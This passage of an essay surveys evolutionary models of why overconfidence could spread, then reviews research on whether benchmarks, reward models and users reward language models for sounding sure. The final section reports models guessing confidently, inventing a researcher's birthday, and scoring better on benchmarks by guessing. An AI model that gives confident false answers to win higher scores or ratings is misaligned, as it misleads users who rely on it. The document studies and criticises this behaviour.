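so it falls from 3/2 when winners and losers pay the same to 1 when winners pay nothing. With normally distributed errors that are small compared with the differences in strength, it falls from 4/5 to 3/5. Cheap victories favour overconfident people because they win more fights as well as losing more.

The advantage can also persist with three contenders. Suppose all three are unbiased, each claims the prize only if she thinks she is stronger than both of the others, and their errors again swamp the real differences in strength. Each then claims about a quarter of the time. Both rivals hold back 9/16 of the time, so anyone who makes an extra claim has to fight 7/16 of the time. The strongest person always gets the prize if she claims it. The middle one gets it three quarters of the time, when the strongest holds back, and the weakest gets it 9/16 of the time, when both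 rivals hold back. On average, an extra claim gains about 0.77*r* − 0.44*c*, which is positive when *r*/*c* is above 0.57.

This threshold is lower than the 2/3 for two people, because people who doubt that they can beat two rivals claim less often and leave more prizes for anyone who overrates herself. If fighting two rivals costs twice as much as fighting one, the threshold rises to about 0.65, just below the figure for two people. The result also depends on how people decide whether to claim. If they claimed whenever they thought they could beat one rival, they would claim more often, and overconfident people would find fewer prizes unopposed.

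### Hawks and Doves

Johnson and Fowler's model contains a version of a much older one as a special case. The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. They defined a stable strategy in a 1973 paper, *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

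In the Hawk-Dove game, members of one species compete for something they could share. Hawks escalate until one of them is injured, while Doves back down from a Hawk and share with another Dove. In an example from Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the resource is worth 2 and an injury is worth −10. The population settles at 20% Hawks and 80% Doves. Above 20%, Hawks would injure each other too often, and below it, each Hawk would meet more Doves and take the resource from them.

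In Johnson and Fowler's model, a person who is overconfident enough always claims the prize, however strong her rival looks, and so behaves like a Hawk. Someone underconfident enough never claims it and behaves like a Dove. If these are the only two types, real strength still decides who wins a fight but no longer affects who gets into one. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, so each earns *r*/2 − *c* on average. A Hawk who meets a Dove earns *r*, and a Dove always earns nothing.

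The population settles when Hawks earn no more than Doves do. If *x* is the share of Hawks, this happens when

*x*(*r*/2 − *c*) + (1 − *x*)*r* = 0

which gives *x* = *r*/(*r*/2 + *c*). If *r*/*c* is 2 or more, Hawks earn at least as much as Doves even when there are no Doves left to exploit, and everyone becomes a Hawk.

Johnson and Fowler's model differs slightly from the classic Hawk-Dove game in that two Doves do not share the prize, because neither claims it. If we set *r* at 2 and *c* at 5, two Hawks lose 4 each on average, as they do in Memorial University's example. But a third of the population become Hawks, compared with a fifth in the classic game, because Doves get nothing from each other and so are easier to displace.

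The people in Johnson and Fowler's model are less extreme than Hawks and Doves, since a person with a moderate bias still pays some attention to her rival's strength. This is why the model can predict how overconfident people will be. A Hawk always fights, but a person whose bias equals her perception error fights only when she thinks she will win.

### No bluffing and no audience

A rival in this model perceives a woman's real capability, plus or minus his own error. Her bias *k* doesn't affect what he perceives, so it makes him no more likely to back down. She wins more prizes only because she claims more often, including some prizes he would not have contested. Most other explanations of how overconfidence helps people rely on observers mistaking it for ability, or on its effects on morale and persistence. Johnson and Fowler's model includes neither, so it shows that overconfidence could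 spread even if it impressed nobody, but it doesn't explain why groups give status to overconfident people.

In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), moderately overconfident simulated states come to dominate even though states see each other's strength without error.

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing to the model. Each player has a real capability, an inflated belief about it, and a separate level of bluffing that makes her look stronger to others. Players compare what they believe about themselves with what their rivals display. They compete with their neighbours on a network and copy the overconfidence and bluffing levels of those who do better.

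Bluffing gives people another reason to be overconfident. Suppose everyone looks stronger than they are by 0.5. A woman who judges herself accurately will hold back from rivals up to 0.5 weaker than she is, because they look stronger. If she overrates herself by 0.5, the two mistakes cancel out and she claims the resource when she should. When Li and colleagues let players copy one another with no punishment for bluffing, the whole population ended up with high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence.

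They then added punishment to the model. When a fight revealed the players' real strength, a player caught bluffing could lose her reputation, and her overconfidence and bluffing both dropped to the lowest levels in the population. This greatly reduced overconfidence where fights were common, but bluffing was harder to remove because a player benefits immediately whenever a rival backs down. Weaker players were punished most often. Stronger players ended up more overconfident and bluffed more, since they could expect to win if challenged.

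The prize-to-cost ratio made little difference to overconfidence in these simulations, whereas in Johnson and Fowler's model it determines whether people become overconfident. The simulations differ from their model in several ways, including the network, the punishment and the absence of random errors in judging rivals, so we cannot attribute the contrast to bluffing alone. But the contrast suggests that the thresholds of 3/2 and 0.7 are specific to contests in which people misjudge their rivals at random and nobody is trying to mislead them.

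Even in that kind of contest, critics question whether selection favours the false belief itself, because an unbiased person who claimed the resource just as often would earn as much.

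## Does selection favour the false belief or only the bold behaviour?

If someone with an accurate view of herself would claim the same prizes as an overconfident person, Johnson and Fowler's model can explain why people are bold but not why they overrate themselves.

### An accurate person who claims as often

Suppose again that a prize is worth 2 and a fight costs 1, that people misjudge a rival's strength by 0.5 in either direction, and that everyone overrates their own strength by 0.5. A newcomer joins who knows exactly how strong she is, how far her impressions of rivals can be wrong, and how often rivals claim. She claims a prize only if she expects to gain by it.

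A person who judges her own strength accurately meets a rival who looks 0.2 stronger than she is. He is equally likely to be 0.7 stronger or 0.3 weaker. If he is weaker, he claims half the time, and her claim earns 1.5 on average. If he is stronger, he always claims, and she loses 1. Her average gain from claiming is 0.25, so she claims. An overconfident person would also claim, but her reason would be that she thinks she is stronger by 0.3.

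| How the rival looks | Chance that she is stronger | Average earnings from a claim | Accurate newcomer | Overconfident person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 1.2 weaker | 100% | 1.5 | Claims | Claims |
| 0.2 weaker | 50% | 0.25 | Claims | Claims |
| 0.2 stronger | 50% | 0.25 | Claims | Claims |
| 0.8 or 1.2 stronger | 0% | −1 | Holds back | Holds back |

The two women make the same choice in every row and earn the same amount, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

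Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argued in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that explanations based on winning conflicts or deceiving others had paid too little attention to this difference. They distinguished cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. The overconfident woman in the table has a cognitive bias because her belief is wrong, but she has no outcome bias because her choices earn as much as possible.

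In *Evolution*, a commentary published alongside Johnson and Fowler's paper, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) also described two ways the brain might produce the winning strategy. People could overestimate their strength and fight only when they think they are stronger. Or they could be perfectly rational, with no overconfidence, and sometimes knowingly fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. Van Veelen and Nowak left it to future studies to find out which describes people better.

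They also suggested that overconfidence might spread when only the best performers succeed, much as people who take bigger gambles win promotions. The same objection applies, because someone who knew the odds but gambled as often as an overconfident person would be just as likely to succeed.

Johnson and Fowler accept that a rational person could behave in the same way. In *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), they and two co-authors write that the behaviour in the contest model is equivalent to that of a fully informed rational actor who adds a particular "risk premium" to every decision. They argue that bias leads to equally good decisions with much less information. The rational actor has to know the value of the prize, the cost of a fight, the size of her errors and the habits of her rivals, while an overconfident person only has to compare her impressions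 of her own strength and her rival's.

The model also offers an explanation for people's attitudes to risk, which economists often take as given. Where prizes are large and fighting does little harm, selection produces people who act as if they liked risk.

### What accuracy is worth when the stakes change

The newcomer's knowledge becomes useful when prizes vary. Suppose one prize in five is worth only 1. Claiming such a prize when the rival looks about equally strong loses 0.25 on average, so the newcomer leaves it alone. The overconfident woman claims it anyway, because her rule ignores the value of the prize. Half of all meetings are with rivals who look about equally strong, so when the prize is small the newcomer earns 0.125 more per meeting than the overconfident woman. Averaged over all meetings, the newcomer earns 0.425 and the overconfident woman 0.4.

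Accurate people will spread if the time and effort of weighing the odds reduce the newcomer's payoff by less than 0.025 per meeting, and overconfident people will do better if the reduction is larger. The contest model leaves out this reduction, so it cannot show whether selection favours the false belief.

### Why a bias can be better than fewer mistakes

Defenders of the evolutionary argument place it within error management theory, which concerns decisions where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that the theory can explain biases as different as misjudging when an approaching object will hit us and misjudging our social prospects.

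A smoke alarm is the standard example. It can make two mistakes, going off when someone burns toast or staying silent during a fire. Because a missed fire is far worse, manufacturers make alarms so sensitive that most of their mistakes are false alarms. Similarly, people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which does little harm, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that acting when we should not costs 1, and failing to act when we should costs *z*. If *p* is the chance that we should act, acting costs 1 − *p* on average and not acting costs *pz*. We should act when

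*p* > 1 / (1 + *z*)

If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, we should act when the chance that acting is right is above 50%. If failing to act is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it is nine times as bad, to 10%. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that most of this fall comes from small differences in how bad the two mistakes are, and that larger differences lower the threshold only a little more.

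In the contest, the decision is difficult when the rival looks 0.2 stronger or weaker. A mistaken claim loses *c*, and mistakenly holding back forgoes *r* − *c*/2, so *z* is *r*/*c* − 1/2. The threshold falls below 50% when *r*/*c* is above 3/2, the same point at which overconfidence becomes advantageous in Johnson and Fowler's model. The logic of error management therefore applies to the contest model, although Johnson and Fowler did not assume it.

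But the calculation gives a reason to act on weak evidence, not a reason to misjudge it. McKay and Efferson use the actor George Clooney as an example. Suppose he knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, and rejection matters so little to him that a 1% chance would be enough for him to try. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will reject him. A stranger might think he was deluded about his charm, even though he knows the odds.

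Some applications of the theory involve no beliefs. Johnson and colleagues describe Foster and Kokko's model of superstition, in which animals do well by fleeing from harmless noises. Foster and Kokko deliberately assumed nothing about what the animals believed, so their result also applies to bacteria. Since bacteria do not overrate themselves, showing that a bold or cautious bias is advantageous does not establish that false beliefs evolved.

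### Three ways to be bold

McKay and Efferson argue that we cannot infer someone's beliefs from her behaviour. In their model, a person may be readier to avoid the costlier mistake because she thinks it more likely that she is in the situation where that mistake is possible, because she exaggerates how much worse the mistake is, or because she is surer that the costs differ at all.

A woman who launches a product against a stronger competitor may overrate her chance of beating him. Or she may judge that chance correctly but exaggerate the profits, or think that missing an opportunity in this kind of market is worse than failing. Only overrating her chance is overconfidence. She could even underrate it and still launch, if she exaggerated the profits enough.

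McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory can explain false beliefs only if it also assumes that people have a limited ability to form the beliefs the evidence supports. Without that assumption, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

### Why evolution might settle for a false belief

Johnson and colleagues accept that such a limit is necessary and argue that it exists. People cannot keep track of how likely and how harmful every mistake would be, and would often get the calculation wrong if they tried. A biased belief might also take the brain less effort to produce, or allow faster decisions. It might have been easier for an existing capacity, such as self-assessment, to change through evolution than for a new one for weighing risks to develop.

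An animal that weighed every risk perfectly might do best, but if half-developed versions of this ability did worse than a simple bias, natural selection would remove them before the full version could appear.

These arguments make it plausible that evolution did not make people perfect calculators. They are less convincing as arguments for overconfidence, because a bold habit is also quick and takes little mental effort. The overconfident woman overestimates her own strength by 0.5 and follows the rule "claim if you think you are stronger". She would make the same choices, with no more information, if she judged herself accurately and followed the rule "claim unless the rival looks at least 0.5 stronger".

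The accurate woman with the bold habit would have an advantage outside the contest. Someone who sincerely overrates her strength may also train too little, or agree to carry a load that injures her. A bold habit need not affect those decisions. Selection could still favour a general bias in self-assessment if boldness was beneficial in most of the decisions people faced, or if evolution could not change their habits only in contests.

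Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that people do not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, including Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that people are not Bayesian at all. This is evidence that people do not calculate perfectly, but their errors need not be biased in their own favour.

Loss aversion may be evidence that the false belief has a use beyond making people bold. If evolution had favoured overconfidence only for the boldness it produces, we would not expect it also to favour loss aversion, which makes people cautious. It makes more sense that people have both biases if, as Dawson and de Meza argue, overconfidence also impresses others. But the two biases may have evolved for unrelated reasons, or matter in different kinds of decision.

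### When rivals react to the belief

A false belief can bring rewards that bold behaviour alone cannot if rivals know about the belief and change their plans. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 more than its current price. Each block of shares that either trader buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If both judge the value correctly, each buys four blocks. The price rises by 8, so each earns 4 on each block, or 16 in total.

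Now suppose one of them wrongly thinks the share is worth 15 more than its price, and her rival knows this. He expects her to buy heavily and push up the price, so he buys less. She buys six blocks and he buys three. The price rises by 9, leaving a profit of 3 per block, so she earns 18 and he earns 9. The table shows what a trader earns in each case.

| Trader | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
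|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 16 | 9 |
| Overconfident | 18 | 10 |

An overconfident trader earns more than an accurate one against either type of rival, so overconfidence would spread until both traders earned 10. Each would have earned 16 if both had been accurate.

An accurate trader could not get the same result by announcing that she would buy six blocks. If her rival believed her and bought three, she would do better to break her word and buy four and a half, which would earn her 20.25. He knows this, so he has no reason to believe her. The overconfident trader is convincing because she thinks buying six blocks is her best choice, so her false belief commits her to doing it.

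The benefit disappears if her rival does not know what she believes, because he then buys four blocks as usual. If she still buys six, she earns 12, less than the 16 she would earn by judging the value correctly. Hidden overconfidence therefore harms her, although it can help in Johnson and Fowler's contest, where no one reacts to a rival's self-belief.

People can also commit themselves without a false belief. If the trader's fund paid her a bonus of 3 for each block she bought, and her rival knew about the contract, she would buy six blocks even if she judged the value perfectly. Someone known to hate losing might have the same effect on rivals. The argument shows that selection can favour commitment. Overconfidence is one form of commitment that people can carry from one contest to the next without a contract.

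It also differs from self-deception theory, in which a person gains because others share her high opinion of herself. Here her rival knows she is wrong but gives way because she will act on her mistake.

### When markets remove mistaken people

Traders who make mistakes can also lose the money they need to keep trading. *The roots of rationality*, a review of research on adaptive decision-making, lists this kind of market selection alongside cultural and genetic evolution. Market selection can work against overconfident people when no rival backs off.

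Suppose people repeatedly bet a fixed share *f* of their wealth at even odds, and win 60% of the time. Their wealth typically grows at a rate of

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

per bet, which is highest when they bet 20%. Someone who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible but overrates her chance of winning will bet more than that.

| Believed chance of winning | Share of wealth bet | Typical change in wealth per bet |
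|---|---|---|
| 60% (accurate) | 20% | +2.0% |
| 60% (accurate, but very cautious) | 5% | +0.9% |
| 65% | 30% | +1.5% |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% |
| 80% | 60% | −8.1% |

After 500 bets, the accurate bettor who stakes 20% of her money each time is typically about 15 times richer than the one who believes her chance is 65%. But that slightly overconfident bettor is about 20 times richer than an accurate one who stakes only 5%. Someone who believes her chance is 80% soon goes broke. Accurate traders therefore drive out overconfident ones when they take the right amount of risk, but can fall behind them when they are too cautious.

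The result depends on how much each person bets, so here too selection acts on behaviour. A slightly overconfident bettor succeeds only because her mistake offsets some other reason for holding back, as it does for the cautious chief executives in Goel and Thakor's model. The example also assumes that the odds stay fixed and that no new bettors join. In real markets, new overconfident traders can keep replacing those who lose their money.

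### Bluffers, neighbours and warring states

More complicated models often have the same difficulty, because they represent a belief as a number that changes what players do. In Li and colleagues' simulations without punishment, the players who bluffed least disappeared first. The more overconfident players gained an advantage only once all the survivors were bluffing heavily.

This order supports the explanation that overconfidence helped players cope with bluffing rivals. But a player who knew that everyone was bluffing could discount what she saw and judge herself accurately. Li and colleagues did not include such players, so their model shows that overconfidence can correct for bluffing, but not that selection would favour it over scepticism.

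The correction can also go too far. When Li and colleagues let players overrate themselves by more than anyone could bluff, and left out punishment, players fought more often and discovered one another's real strength. Average bluffing then fell back to its starting point, the middle of its range.

In the war model by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, if overconfidence only makes a simulated state more willing to attack, a state that knew its own strength and attacked just as often should do equally well.

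In Szolnoki and Chen (2018), *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players*, players on a grid either cooperate with their neighbours or defect, which means exploiting them. They then compare their earnings with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's strategy, level of confidence or both. Overconfident players exaggerate their own earnings, so they seldom copy anyone. This is the main reason they eventually take over the whole population.

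Their reluctance also helps cooperation survive. Suppose a cooperator earns 2 and a neighbouring defector earns 2.2. With the settings in one of Szolnoki and Chen's simulations, an accurate cooperator would copy the defector 88% of the time, but one who exaggerates her earnings by 20% would do so only 12% of the time. If the defector exaggerates by 20% too, her chance of copying the cooperator also falls, from 12% to 0.2%. Exaggeration still slows the spread of defection much more, because defection relied on being copied often.

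The benefit disappeared when players met at random instead of staying among the same neighbours. It also required overconfidence to be moderate, because players who exaggerated their earnings too much stopped changing. Underconfident populations also cooperated more than accurate ones, though less than overconfident ones.

This model comes closer to explaining a false belief, because a person who thinks she is doing well has no reason to adopt someone else's more modest view of herself. But stubbornness would have the same effect, and the model does not show whether people hold the false belief or are just stubborn.

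### How to test belief against behaviour

Watching people compete cannot settle the question, because accurate and overconfident people may make the same choices. Marshall and colleagues add that evidence on cognitive biases is difficult to collect because the biases are subjective experiences. An experiment would have to measure people's beliefs as well as their behaviour.

For example, researchers could have pairs of people compete for prizes of different values, at different costs. Before each contest, participants would privately estimate their chance of winning and be paid in a way that rewards honest answers. If people claimed larger prizes more often while their estimates stayed accurate, they would be weighing the stakes. If their estimates were too high and they claimed any prize they thought they would win, whatever its value, they would be following Johnson and Fowler's rule. If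 their estimates rose with the value of the prize, the stakes would be changing their beliefs.

Some behaviour suggests that people and animals respond directly to stakes. Johnson and colleagues note that small birds take more risks to find food as night approaches, because they need enough energy to survive the night, and that more people enter a lottery when the prize is larger. Neither behaviour fits a fixed rule that ignores the prize. But nobody recorded the birds' beliefs, and lottery players may also become more hopeful when the prize is large.

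Moore and Healy found that people overrate themselves relative to others on easy quizzes and underrate themselves on hard ones, which does not fit a general bias toward overconfidence. The contest model predicts that confidence depends on prizes, costs and uncertainty about rivals, but it does not explain why the difficulty of a quiz would reverse the error. The model could still apply to contests over things that mattered throughout human evolution, such as food or territory, because a trivia quiz is very different from those contests.

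In a further experiment, researchers could tell some participants how highly their rivals privately rate themselves and not tell others. If overconfidence works as a commitment, it should help only when rivals know about it, but if it works by leading people to make more claims, it should help in both groups. Naturally confident people may differ from others in ability, so researchers would need to assign confidence at random, perhaps with partly random feedback as in Schwardmann and van der Weele's interviews.

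Van Veelen and Nowak suggest studying links with financial trading, decisions to go to war and fights between animals. Trading is probably the easiest place to separate belief from boldness, since a trader's private forecasts can be compared with the size of her investments. A trader whose forecasts are too certain is overconfident, while one who forecasts accurately but invests heavily is willing to take risks. Over a few good years, their profits could look the same.

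## Do users and tests reward AI systems for sounding sure?

Belief is also hard to separate from behaviour in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their answers can sound sure whether or not they are right. These models learn to produce text by training on large collections of writing, and developers then train them further to give answers people find useful.

The people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones, the tests that developers use to compare models may reward guessing, and customers may choose the model that always sounds sure. Because developers keep and sell the versions that do well, each of these preferences would select for confidence.

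Overconfident people sincerely believe their own claims, but it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. Researchers can still measure how sure a model's answers sound and how often those answers are right. They can often also read the probability the model computes for an answer, which users don't normally see.

### How sure models sound and how often they are right

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including trivia, logic problems and reading passages. On average, the models estimated an 88% chance that their answer was right, but 79% of the answers were right. They were overconfident on logic problems and at spotting false answers, but underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, which were easier for them.

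To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age of death. Each model also gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

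| Type of model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Extra overconfidence when the best possible chance of success falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 points |
| Other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 7.3 points |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were well calibrated on average and reacted much more to difficulty. But calculating these probabilities from remembered life tables is easier than noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

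Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the pattern in people is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, much as in Moore and Healy's model. If the same is true of language models, they could be overconfident on hard questions even if nobody rewarded them for it, though rewards could still make it worse.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

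Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 70 of the questions correctly. On the other 30, the cautious model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right 20% of the time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 76 | 4 |

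If wrong answers lose no points, the guessing model wins, because even a guess that is unlikely to be right might raise its score. But it has also given 24 people false information.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer then earns on average

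*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) A three-point penalty set the same threshold for confident speakers in the earlier example about status.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They want to change the main benchmarks, because adding a few tests for false answers would do little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

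Their argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on such a test, but it doesn't show how much developers have changed their models to score well. The link between tests and model behaviour is more direct when developers train on a benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a model that was trained on school maths problems with no reward for declining to answer, and links this training to invented results on later tasks where it should have declined.

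Most of these tests reward answering, but not sounding sure. On a multiple-choice test, "probably Canberra" and "definitely Canberra" earn the same point. The scoring can explain why a model answers questions it should decline, but not why it leaves out "probably".

Tests that use one language model to grade another can also penalize expressions of uncertainty. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an early study using models that are now old, an AI judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added phrases expressing degrees of certainty to GPT-4o's answers, the judge preferred them in only 22.8%. It penalized phrases that expressed doubt especially heavily.

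### When wrong answers cost points

Scoring does not seem to be the whole problem, because telling models that mistakes lose points may not stop them from guessing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors, but the models kept answering hard questions and their scores collapsed. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying the best decision rule to the models' own confidence did improve scores, so their confidence contained useful information that did not affect their decisions.

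Other studies, reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), found that models declined more questions as the penalty or the required confidence rose, but not by the right amount. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the required confidence was only 10%, so it probably passed up many answers worth giving. Some models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. In one study, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

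In this, the models behave a little like the people in Johnson and Fowler's contest, though perhaps for quite different reasons.

Developers can also penalise wrong answers during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model began with about 70% of its answers right, so with a deduction above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points, answering every question should have scored worse on average than always saying "I don't know".

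With a penalty of about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of problems. Its accuracy rose past the new break-even point of 75% within 40 training steps, so answering went back to scoring better on average than declining. With a penalty of about 9.4, the break-even point was 90%, but the model's accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, and it soon stopped answering the training problems altogether. Neither penalty produced a model that answered the easy problems and declined the hard ones.

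*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty for wrong answers may not be enough, because it makes answering worthwhile only when a model's chance of being right is high but does not ensure that the model can estimate that chance. Penalties can fail to deter sincerely overconfident people for the same reason.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to estimate its chance of being right, using a proper scoring rule that, like Moore and Healy's payments to students, rewards honest probabilities. A simple version deducts the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, the model loses 0.21 points on average by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

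Some commercial incentives also favour calibration, because false answers damage trust in a product. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes training it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. These exercises made up about 3% of the final reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The developer reports that the model became more selective without refusing everything. The training also treated a hedged answer as a refusal, which gives the model a reason to commit or decline, but not to give a useful answer with a warning.

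### How users judge confident answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions and the model's answers, usually with an explanation. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the explanation. For some participants, the researchers varied the explanation's length and whether it began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure".

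People trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer or gave a longer explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When participants saw ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their own errors.

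Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. Participants' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone the right one.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured what people do with a model's answer, as well as what they think of it. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw hard geography questions, each with the beginning of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

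Users relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, and relied less when the model hedged. On a separate test in English, about 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, so a user would rely on a false answer about 7% of the time (0.66 × 0.11). The risk was about 12% in Japanese, even though the model hedged more often in that language. Readers used to hedging seem to have given it less weight.

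An answer can win trust without words like "definitely". Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Similarly, members of the weight-guessing groups gained status through a firm manner rather than boasts.

Models seem to hedge less than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people trying to persuade quiz-takers used hedging words about 40% more often than models did. That may be one reason the models were more persuasive, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of hedging from that of other differences in the writing.

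### When admitting doubt helps the user

Hedging is useful if it marks the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong proposals when it did not hedge. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the wrong proposals, acceptance of those fell to 34%, and acceptance of the right ones did not change significantly. Hedges placed using the system's own measure of uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong proposals and 13 right ones. With these hedges, acceptance fell by 16 points for wrong proposals and 18 points for right ones, though neither fall was statistically significant.

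If a model cannot identify its own mistakes, making it hedge may reduce users' trust in its good answers. Better calibration would reduce that loss of trust, so developers have more to gain from honest hedging as their models get better at judging their own answers.

Users may not reward hedging even when it helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. A company that measures satisfaction or use could easily conclude that the hedges made its product worse.

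People do ask for honesty about uncertainty. Everyone interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage. But one participant took "very confident" to mean that the system had checked its answer, which a statement of confidence does not imply.

### What the people who rate answers prefer

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even slightly dislike doubt, that preference can influence every answer the model later gives.

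In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were biased against hedged answers. They did not prefer emphatic answers either, which were slightly more common among the answers they rejected. Models trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while versions without that training used more hedges.

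*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. An AI system marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its choices with the votes. They scored each trait from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait had no relationship to the votes.

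| Trait of the answer | Relationship to users' votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |

The preference for confidence is modest. If one answer in every pair were more confident than the other, a value of 0.10 would mean the more confident one won about 55% of the votes. But confidence predicted votes almost as well as correctness did.

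The comparison cannot show that answers won votes because they sounded confident, since confident answers may also have been longer or more accurate. The AI system that judged which answers were more correct may also have mistaken confidence for correctness.

Randomly changing the wording avoids the first problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared the same answers with and without a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models tested, including some of the best available, preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

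The human bias against doubt thus also appears in the programs that train language models, even when the answers are wrong. How much of this bias comes from raters is less certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the text that models first learn from also shapes how they express doubt.

Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedged answers. They compared a model's internal activity for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed the part of the activity that distinguished the two. The reward models then preferred hedged answers on questions where they had ranked the answers wrongly, and plain answers where they had ranked them correctly. The change affects only the reward models, so users who dislike hedges would still vote against hedged answers.

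### When users find out that an answer was wrong

People punish a confident candidate more once they learn his real score, and users can react similarly to AI systems. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how often an overconfident system was right. They revised their general trust faster after wrong answers (an estimated rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). They apparently noticed that a confident mistake is more informative about such a system than another confident success.

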